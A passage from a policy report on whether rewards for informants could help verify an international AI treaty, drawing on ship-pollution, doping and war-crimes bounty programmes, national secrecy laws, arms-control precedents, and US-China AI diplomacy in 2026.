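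An informant's report led to the first investigation under the act, according to USADA, the American anti-doping agency. The defendant, Eric Lira, was a Texan who supplied drugs to athletes before the Tokyo Olympics of 2021. Because he was an American supplier rather than a foreign official, the case was much less provocative than critics had feared.

A later case, involving 23 Chinese swimmers who tested positive for a banned drug in 2021, was more contentious. WADA had accepted that contamination was the cause. When the Justice Department opened an investigation in 2024, WADA said the investigation confirmed the international concerns about the act, according to China Daily, a Chinese state-owned newspaper. Investigators summoned the head of World Aquatics, the sport's governing body, to testify. In Ahram Online's *US not the world's anti-doping policeman*, Banka accused the Americans of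 creating "a parallel anti-doping system" and said chaos would follow if other countries copied them.

In August 2024, months into the dispute, WADA announced that it would refer USADA to its compliance committee, which could have jeopardised American plans to host the 2028 and 2034 Olympics, according to CGTN (2024), a Chinese state broadcaster. USADA accused WADA of allowing a cover-up, and in a later statement was still attacking WADA's plans for testing at major events.

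The act did not cause all of this, since the two agencies disagreed about how WADA had handled the swimmers and might have done so without the act. But the case shows how an international body could retaliate. An AI inspectorate that resented a national bounty might begin closer inspections of the country that offered it, and the accused country would probably encourage this.

### Rewards for catching war criminals

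The US State Department offers up to $5 million for information that leads to the arrest, transfer or conviction of certain foreigners accused of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, many of them fugitives from the international tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. The programme paid out more than $8 million between 1998 and early 2021 and helped bring more than 20 people to justice (State Department OIG, *Inspection of the Office of Global Criminal Justice*, 2021), or roughly $400,000 per person.

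Beth Van Schaack, then the American ambassador for global criminal justice, called the programme "remarkably successful" and credited it with helping in 25 cases before international tribunals, according to VOA's *Global Criminal Justice Rewards Program*. Her claim is hard to verify, because State Department inspectors found that the programme had no monitoring plan and no way to evaluate its results. Nobody knows how many of the fugitives in those cases police would have caught without the rewards.

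In the tribunal cases, the American money paid for help in finding people whom prosecutors at an international court had already accused, whereas an AI bounty would pay for reports of violations. A fugitive's government could call the tribunal biased, but could hardly claim that the United States had invented the accusation by paying for it. The Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić hid for years in Serbia, which eventually offered a large reward of its own for him. Police arrested him there in 2011.

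Congress has not applied the same rules to Americans. Its *War Crimes Rewards Expansion Act* (2022) provides rewards for the arrest of "certain foreign nationals", and the United States has never joined the International Criminal Court (ICC). The inspectors found that the office in charge of the rewards had also been carrying out the government's executive orders on that court. Other governments could fairly call this hypocritical, but it seems to have mattered less than the double standard in sport, probably because the tribunals made the accusations.

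### An informant before the Rwandan genocide

None of these programmes pays people to report an atrocity before it happens. In *Incentivizing and Protecting Informants Prior to Mass Atrocities Such as Genocide* (2006), Jensen, an American military lawyer, proposed one that would. He argued that genocide needs so many participants that insiders always know about it early. The case for paying AI insiders has the same logic.

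His main example is an informant known as Jean-Pierre. In January 1994 he told Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, that death squads were listing Tutsis and could kill a thousand of them in the capital within 20 minutes of an order. Jean-Pierre asked to exchange his Rwandan francs for dollars and requested passports that would take him and his family to a friendly Western country. UN headquarters refused the travel papers because it could not take part in "covert" activities. Jean-Pierre had disappeared by the end of the month. The genocide began in April and killed as many as 800,000 people.

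UN headquarters also told Dallaire to do nothing with the information except pass it to the Rwandan authorities, although some of the plotters were in the government. The information-sharing rule in the 2025 AI draft could expose an American or Chinese engineer in the same way.

Jensen proposed a more generous system, in which the UN Human Rights Council would run anonymous hotlines and forward credible reports to the Security Council and the ICC, whose prosecutors would assess them. Informants who helped investigators and testified would receive money from a fund, immunity from national and international courts, and resettlement abroad. The cost would be small, since Jensen cites an estimate that the Yugoslav and Rwandan tribunals cost $275 million a year, about 34 times what the American reward programme had paid out in more than two decades.

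He thought protection would attract more informants than money would, and Jean-Pierre's requests support that view. Jensen also cites a comparison of American state laws, which found that laws combining rewards with protection worked much better than laws offering protection alone. Those informants lived in a country with working courts, so the finding may not apply to people who must first escape a dictatorship.

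One of Jensen's safeguards would be dangerous in an AI treaty. He suggested that the ICC could prosecute people who made false claims or hand them over to the government they had accused, which would be keen to punish them. This would deter liars, but also honest insiders whose claims inspectors could not confirm.

Jensen admitted that no informant can make governments act. Besides Jean-Pierre's warning, Dallaire had heard from senior Hutu officers that militias were planning massacres. A larger reward could have produced more warnings, but the UN had not acted on those it already had. A veto in the AI treaty's Executive Council could likewise prevent action on a tip.

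### Which differences mattered?

The table compares the three American programmes.

| | Ship pollution | Doping | War crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was accused? | Shipping companies and their officers | Russian officials, but so far mainly individuals under the act | Individual fugitives |
| Was the enforcing country a rival? | Seldom | Often, in both sport and politics | Sometimes, of the government that a fugitive had served |
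| Who tested the evidence? | An American court, before any payment | An American court, if prosecutors bring charges | Often an international tribunal |
| Did the enforcing country accept the same rules? | Yes | Partly, since its main leagues are exempt | No |

Three cases are too few to isolate the effect of each condition, but they suggest that applying the same rules to everyone matters most when the enforcing country also makes the accusations. The United States could exempt its own citizens from the war-crimes rewards without much damage because the tribunals made the accusations. WADA objected at once when the United States exempted its own sports leagues from an act that let it accuse foreigners directly.

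The doping dispute also arose without any payments. WADA objected to an American claim to try foreigners for breaking a shared code. A government could therefore make an AI bounty less provocative by paying for information without prosecuting anyone. But it would then lose one of the best features of the ship-pollution law, which was that a court tested the informant's story. The government would have to accept either the provocation or an untested story, unless the inspectorate could test the evidence instead.

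### Would a private AI laboratory be like a ship?

Most of the conditions that made the ship awards work could also hold for private AI laboratories. Suppose a treaty member required every company that sold AI services in its territory, domestic or foreign, to declare its training runs each year. A company that hid a run above the treaty's limit would have made a false declaration to that country, much as a ship does when it arrives with a false Oil Record Book. Prosecutors could bring criminal charges under their own law, a court could examine the evidence, and the informant could receive part of the fine.

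Between 1993 and 2017, informants in ship cases received an average of 28.8 percent of the money collected, according to the National Whistleblower Center. If a court fined an AI company $100 million and followed that average, the informant would receive about $29 million, which might tempt even a leading researcher to report. Judges could reduce the award, as Nestal's judge did, if the informant had helped to hide the run.

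The threat works only against companies with something to lose in the country making the threat. Shipping companies can't easily give up American ports, but a Chinese laboratory that earned little in the United States could stop selling there and ignore the fine. China could pass the same law, the kind of copying WADA feared, but its courts would have little to seize because the leading American laboratories sell little in China.

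Governments could offer the same kind of reward for reporting violations by companies at home. The United States already rewards people who report fraud against its own government. According to Kohn, informants were the source of 91.8 percent of the money it recovered in civil fraud cases in 2017, and they received $392 million. Under a similar program for AI, an American engineer who reported an American company's secret training run would have the protection of the courts and a share of any fine. Such rewards would help an AI treaty by making each government's promise to control its own companies more believable.

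Deciding which foreign laboratories count as private is harder. China already restricts travel by AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so it would probably treat an American reward for reporting on either as an attack on a national asset. A company that hid a training run at its government's request would in effect be running a state project.

### Would a state project meet any of the conditions?

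A secret project run by the state would meet almost none of these conditions. The accused would be a government, which another country's criminal court cannot force to pay a fine, and the government offering the bounty would usually be its main rival. No court would hear the evidence before the accusation became a diplomatic quarrel. The closest precedent is the Sochi Winter Olympics, where the Russian security service tampered with doping samples. The American law that followed has done more to catch a supplier in Texas than to catch the officers who entered the laboratory.

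A bounty might work better against the companies that supply a state project than against the project itself. These companies buy the chips, ship them through other countries and provide the cooling equipment. Many of them do business abroad, and a court could try them for smuggling or fraud without putting a foreign government on trial. The chip-smuggling bill before Congress would work this way.

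The war-crimes rewards could also be a model for finding missing chips. Just as a tribunal names a fugitive, the inspectorate could publish the serial numbers of registered chips that had gone missing, and any government could then offer money for help in finding them. A government could do this without accusing anyone, because the parties would already agree that the chips were missing. This would help only with chips that had been registered, and only if no government could veto the list.

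## Would states accept either arrangement, or a mix of the two?

A government that wanted its people to report violations to outsiders would first have to change its criminal law. In Russia, China and the United States, an insider who took evidence of a secret AI project to a foreign government would risk a long prison sentence, and going to an international inspectorate might be no safer.

### Which laws would an insider break?

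As of 2025, Russian prosecutors could have charged an insider under two provisions. Article 275 of the Criminal Code, on treason, covers a citizen who passes state secrets to a foreign state or an international organisation, or who helps either one act against Russia's security. The maximum sentence has been life since 2023. Article 275.1, added in July 2022, makes it a crime merely to establish confidential cooperation with a foreign state or international organisation to help it act against Russia's security. A first message to an inspectorate could bring up to eight years in prison if a court accepted that the inspectorate threatened Russia.

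Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who steals, buys or unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence for an organisation or person outside the country. The usual sentence is five to ten years, the most serious cases can bring life imprisonment, and article 113 allows the death penalty for the gravest. Article 111 does not distinguish between the CIA and an inspectorate that China has joined. The Supreme People's Court has interpreted "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that affect national security and interests, so the address of a data centre would not have to be marked secret to be covered.

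In the United States, the Espionage Act punishes anyone who gives defence information to a foreign government or one of its citizens with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Handing a file on a military AI project to a Chinese or French inspector could break this law. An engineer at a private laboratory would be more likely to be charged under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government.

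The same act makes it a lesser offence to take a trade secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. A prosecutor could argue that a $2 million reward is such a benefit, so an American engineer could be in a worse legal position for making a paid report than an unpaid one. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to report a suspected crime, but only if they tell a lawyer or a federal, state or local official.

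### What would a party have to amend?

A treaty-body reward could require only a small legal change. The treaty would already oblige each government to declare its large clusters, including their locations and chip counts. A party could therefore legislate that facts it has promised to declare are not state or trade secrets when someone reports them to the inspectorate. The engineer could then report the address of her building, the number of servers and the dates of a training run, but would still commit a crime if she handed over the model.

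That exemption would work less well for reports about research. To show that a team had broken a research ban, an insider would probably have to describe the team's method, which no government would have promised to declare.

A national bounty would need a much larger concession. A party would have to let its citizens sell information to a rival's diplomats or intelligence officers, and trust the rival to accept only the permitted facts. The Chinese and American legislatures seem very unlikely to vote for this. A rival can offer a bounty without the accused state's consent, but anyone who answers it would still be breaking the law at home.

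European countries have already made a change of the smaller kind. A 2019 European Union directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law, including those who go to EU institutions instead of their own governments. In late 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for people with knowledge of AI companies. But the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, so it would not help someone who worked on a military project. It also doesn't require anyone to pay informants.

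A large power might limit its consent, as the United States did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 1998 law that carried out the convention let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and prohibited inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. A similar national security exception in an AI law could remove an insider's protection whenever the president called a project a matter of national security, and a secret government project would almost certainly qualify.

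### Do treaties that protect spy satellites protect informants?

Arms-control treaties have protected some kinds of spying since 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the first agreement limiting strategic weapons. In both, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" or deliberately hide things from them. Neither text defined the term, but both governments understood it to mean satellites, radars and similar instruments.

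An informant is not a technical means on any ordinary reading. In 1985 the Soviet Union arrested Adolf Tolkachev, a radar engineer whom the CIA had paid for military secrets, and executed him the following year. The United States had no treaty grounds to object, though it would have had them if the Soviet Union had blinded a satellite that was checking compliance.

The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had to decide in the 1990s whether intelligence could justify an inspection. China and several other countries feared that states with the best intelligence services would use their findings as a pretext for intrusive inspections. Under the 1996 compromise, a request for an inspection may rest on data from the treaty's sensor network, on technical information from states' own monitoring, or on both. A spy's report alone can't support a request. At least 30 of the 51 members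 of the treaty's executive council must also approve the inspection.

When China signed, it declared that it opposed any abuse of verification rights, and listed espionage and human intelligence as examples. The treaty has not entered into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Still, the declaration is probably the best available guide to how China would respond if a government used bought testimony to demand an AI inspection. The 2025 AI draft goes well beyond the 1996 compromise because it would let a party request a challenge inspection based on credible information from any source.

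China has accepted looser terms elsewhere. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined in 1997, a country that requests a challenge inspection must supply the information behind its concern, but that information need not be technical. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. A report from a human source could therefore set off an inspection in China. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so China has never had to undergo one.

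There is no public sign that the IAEA or the chemical weapons inspectorate has ever offered rewards to informants. The IAEA does use intelligence from member states, some of which presumably came from paid sources. This suits the agency, because a government finds, pays and hides the informant, and takes the blame if he turns out to be lying. An inspectorate that ran its own rewards would take on all of this, and its members would have to give it powers they have never given a weapons inspectorate.

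### What would the United States and China each gain?

Whether the two governments would change their laws depends partly on what each expects to learn. Suppose each country has one secret project that 200 people understand, and each American insider has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. Suppose each Chinese insider has only a 0.04 percent chance because her government watches her more closely, and that any reward doubles these chances.

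| Arrangement | Chance that someone reports the Chinese project | Chance that someone reports the American project | Main cost to the United States | Main cost to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards | 8% | 18% | It hears little about China | It may miss American cheating |
| American bounty only | 15% | 18% | China may obstruct inspectors | It loses secrets and skilled staff |
| Chinese bounty only | 8% | 33% | It loses secrets from the leading laboratories | The United States may obstruct inspectors |
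| Rival bounties | 15% | 33% | It loses secrets, and inspections may suffer | It loses secrets and staff, and inspections may suffer |
| Treaty-body reward | 15% | 33% | Its citizens may report to foreigners | Its citizens may report to foreigners |

The figures are only illustrative, but they show why unequal openness matters. Rival bounties would raise China's chance of hearing about an American violation by 15 percentage points, but the American chance of hearing about a Chinese one by only 7. The United States would also have more to lose if informants handed over technical secrets, since its companies lead in AI. It would be better off than with no rewards only if it valued those secrets less than a 7-point gain in detection.

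If offering a bounty provoked no other response, each government would do better to offer one whatever its rival did. A Chinese bounty would expose the same American secrets whether or not the United States had one too. Both governments could end up offering bounties even though both would prefer that neither did. This prisoner's dilemma is the best argument for a reward from the treaty body, which could attract the same reports while its staff refused the secrets.

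The United States might reply that it already suffers most of the harm. If Chinese recruiters posing as consultants are already buying reports from Americans, as the Five Eyes bulletin claims, it might not lose many more secrets to an open Chinese bounty. That makes an American bounty more tempting and leaves the United States with less reason to trade it away in a deal.

Openness could also make rewards more useful to the United States than to China. Americans can talk to journalists, judges and members of Congress without being paid, and some will. If each American insider already had a 2 percent chance of speaking in a year, the chance that someone reported the American project would be 98 percent without a reward. A reward would then add less than two percentage points to China's chance of learning about the American project, but seven to the United States' chance of learning about a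 Chinese one. China would have good reason to call such a scheme one-sided, and might ask for more routine inspections of American sites in return.

A government that intends to keep the treaty has another reason to welcome reports about its own side: it may not know what its companies are doing, and would rather hear about a hidden training run from an engineer than from a rival. This argument would probably persuade Washington more than Beijing, because private companies own the large American AI projects, while Beijing already supervises its companies closely.

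### What had the two governments agreed by December 2026?

Diplomacy in late 2026 had not yet reached any of these choices. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue that September as part of a round of trade talks. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents.

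*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions of the deal, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The passages refer to an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but set no limit on development that an inspector could check. It was also unclear what would count as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify.

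The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

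TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Instruments would be of little use, since a satellite can count missiles but can't show whether an officer approved a strike or a machine chose it. Only people inside the command system would know, and they are among the people most tightly bound by secrecy laws. Monitoring the one AI limit that both leaders have reportedly accepted would therefore depend almost entirely on insiders.

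Washington had also refused in general terms to restrain AI. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports. An international inspectorate that paid American engineers to report American companies would be a clear example of what he opposed.

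Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But contacts between the US and China were increasing. UDN reported that both governments had confirmed another AI dialogue for 27 November, and in early December their leaders were about to meet for the fourth time that year. Their armed forces were also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Since the two governments are struggling to agree on preventing accidents, they are unlikely to agree soon on paying each other's engineers.

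Changes in American politics may not quickly produce a treaty. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. One Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, called for a ban on artificial superintelligence. But a treaty needs a president willing to sign it and the support of two thirds of the Senate, which would require at least 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat voted for it.

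Suspicion of Chinese spying was rising at the same time. Lau and colleagues report that American intelligence officials considered a businesswoman close to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. The affair led members of both parties to demand tighter controls on chip sales. Legislators this suspicious of China would be very unlikely to let insiders report violations to it for a bounty, and might hesitate to allow rewards from any office with Chinese staff.

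### How far does the United States protect its own insiders?

A government that does not protect people who report to its own authorities will find it hard to promise protection to those who report to foreign or international ones. The United States had only partly solved this problem by late 2026. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares rather than sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The company backed down after press coverage, but the law offered him little help, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but the dangers that worried him and his colleagues were not yet illegal.

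His stake was about the size of an average Rewards for Justice payment. For an employee in his position, a $2 million reward would only have replaced what he stood to lose.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. He tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would stop AI companies from punishing current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses or serious dangers to the public. A worker fired for reporting could get the job back with double back pay, but the bill offers no reward.

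It would protect reports to managers, the attorney general, regulators, law enforcement agencies and Congress, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, explain. They support the bill but identify several gaps, some of which would matter under a treaty:

- *Violations.* The bill covers breaches of federal law but not of state law. A treaty limit would count only if Congress had written it into federal law.
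- *Outside evaluators.* Researchers who test a company's models for another organisation may have no protection against that company. Auditors working for an inspectorate could be in the same position.
- *Immigration status.* The bill does not mention retaliation through an employee's visa. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign, and losing a job can mean leaving the country.
- *Public disclosure.* Someone who goes to the press after the official channels have failed would have no protection.

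The protected channels that Gitau and colleagues describe do not include international bodies, so an American who reported directly to an inspectorate would probably be unprotected. The bill also covers only retaliation by employers, not prosecution by governments, which is the greater danger for anyone who reports abroad.

The bill would also encourage reports about people who answered a foreign bounty, because the security weaknesses it covers include lapses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology. An employee who reported a colleague for sending training logs to a Chinese reward office would have legal protection. China offers a stronger incentive, because under 2022 rules its Ministry of State Security pays citizens who report threats to national security, including spies. A worker in China tempted by an American bounty would have to worry that a colleague could collect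 a reward for exposing her.

### Could each state pay for reports against itself?

States would most easily accept a scheme in which each government paid its own residents for reporting violations on its territory to its own authorities. No country would have to rewrite its treason or espionage laws, and the United States and China already pay for similar information. The United States rewards people who report securities fraud, and since 2021 Chinese market regulators have offered up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for reports of serious violations by companies.

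Reporting to home authorities would work best when a company was cheating without its government's knowledge. It would be nearly useless against a government's own secret project, because the violator would control the office receiving the report. If companies committed eight in ten reported violations, and the home authorities acted on 90 percent of reports about companies but only 10 percent of reports about the state, they would act on 74 percent overall. But more than two thirds of the violations they ignored would be the state's own, which the other party would fear most.

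Officials may also let a company off. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, over suspected chip smuggling. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times account that the case moved to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The Commerce Department replied that it had followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 it added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies. An informant watching from inside Megaspeed might well have concluded that reporting was pointless.

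The parties could let an insider take the same facts to the inspectorate, and keep her claim to the reward, if her home office neither opened an investigation nor explained its refusal within 60 days. Governments might accept this more readily than an unrestricted right to report abroad, since they could prevent the outside report by responding in time. But it would endanger the engineer at the secret state data centre, who would have to identify herself to the state two months before she could go to anyone neutral. Anonymous first reports would reduce that danger, but a government might still work out who had sent one.

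### Could national tips pass through the inspectorate?

The treaty could require a government to give any tip it buys to the inspectorate before paying the informant or accusing anyone. China would still object that the evidence came from espionage. The test-ban compromise suggests that the parties might respond by letting an informant point to a site but requiring some technical evidence, such as satellite images or power records, before inspectors ask for a visit.

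The rule would make the tips more accurate as well as easier to accept. In the earlier example, a buyer received 15 true tips and 95 false ones, so only 14 percent were right. If other evidence supports 60 percent of true tips and 5 percent of false ones, inspectors would keep nine true tips and about five false ones, so nearly two thirds would be right. They would also drop six true tips, mostly about small clusters and research teams, which leave few traces and which the other checks are already likely to miss.

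The United States would have its own objection, because its intelligence agencies would have to show what they had bought to an international staff that included Chinese nationals, which might expose a source who was still in place. The agencies would probably hold back their best informants and share only information from those they were willing to lose. In practice, a duty to share would therefore apply to the open bounty, while secret recruitment continued as before. China might still accept this, because it could at least follow up the tips behind an open accusation.

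### Would a jointly funded prize help?

The two governments could instead pay equal amounts into one fund, which would reward anyone who exposed a violation by either. Cost would not be the obstacle, since each government would owe only $40 million a year even if every permitted visit led to a $2 million reward.

The main advantage of a joint fund would be political. A government that had advertised the prize and paid half of it would look foolish if it called the winner a traitor. Leo Szilard's 1961 proposal relied on the same effect by having a president tell citizens that reporting was patriotic. A joint fund would also avoid the charge that one side was buying the other's scientists.

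But the fund alone would do little to deter cheating. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s costs about $31 million, so having to repay a $2 million prize would add only 6 percent to the cost of a violator's chips. The prize would also be of little use to an informant in prison, and a government could agree that its engineer had earned the money but still prosecute her for something else, such as copying a document that the treaty did not allow her to take. The parties would have to publish the list of permitted facts together with the prize and agree on who decides whether an informant has gone beyond that list.

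A joint prize would require both governments to admit publicly that they might cheat. By late 2026 the United States and China had not even agreed on a written version of their understanding about military AI, so such an admission seems a long way off. The prize would probably have to be added later, to strengthen a treaty that was already working.

### Would protection without cash be enough?

A treaty could also promise informants confidentiality, immunity and asylum, but no money. This would match the European directive and the direction of American law, since Grassley's bill protects informants without paying them. Legislators would not have to defend million-dollar payments to people who had worked on a forbidden project. The 2025 AI draft comes close to this, setting out protections in detail and mentioning incentives in a single word.

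Protection without cash would produce fewer reports than the two together, unless money deters as many conscientious people as it attracts. Suppose that the two together would double each insider's yearly chance of reporting, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and that protection alone would raise it to 0.15 percent. The yearly chance of a report on a 200-person project would then rise from 18 percent to 26 percent with protection alone, or to 33 percent with both.

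China might not find this version easier to accept. It restricts travel by AI staff partly because it fears losing talent, and a senior researcher who leaves with his family hurts it more than a $2 million payment to a guard who stays. Dropping the cash removes what Americans might dislike about the scheme, but China would probably object most to the asylum, which remains. As with a national bounty, settling informants in a neutral country would address part of that objection. The parties could also reserve asylum for people whose lives or liberty were in danger.

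States may find it easier to agree on compensation than on a reward. Grassley's bill already gives a wronged employee twice the pay she lost. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and spent two years out of work would receive $1.2 million, more than half the size of the rewards discussed here, and nobody would call it a bounty. An inspectorate could pay on the same basis for lost wages, shares, homes and legal costs. Liars would have little to gain, because someone who had lost nothing would receive nothing. But insiders in low-wage countries would receive much less, and an electrician in China might reasonably decide that two years' pay was not worth the risk of life in prison.
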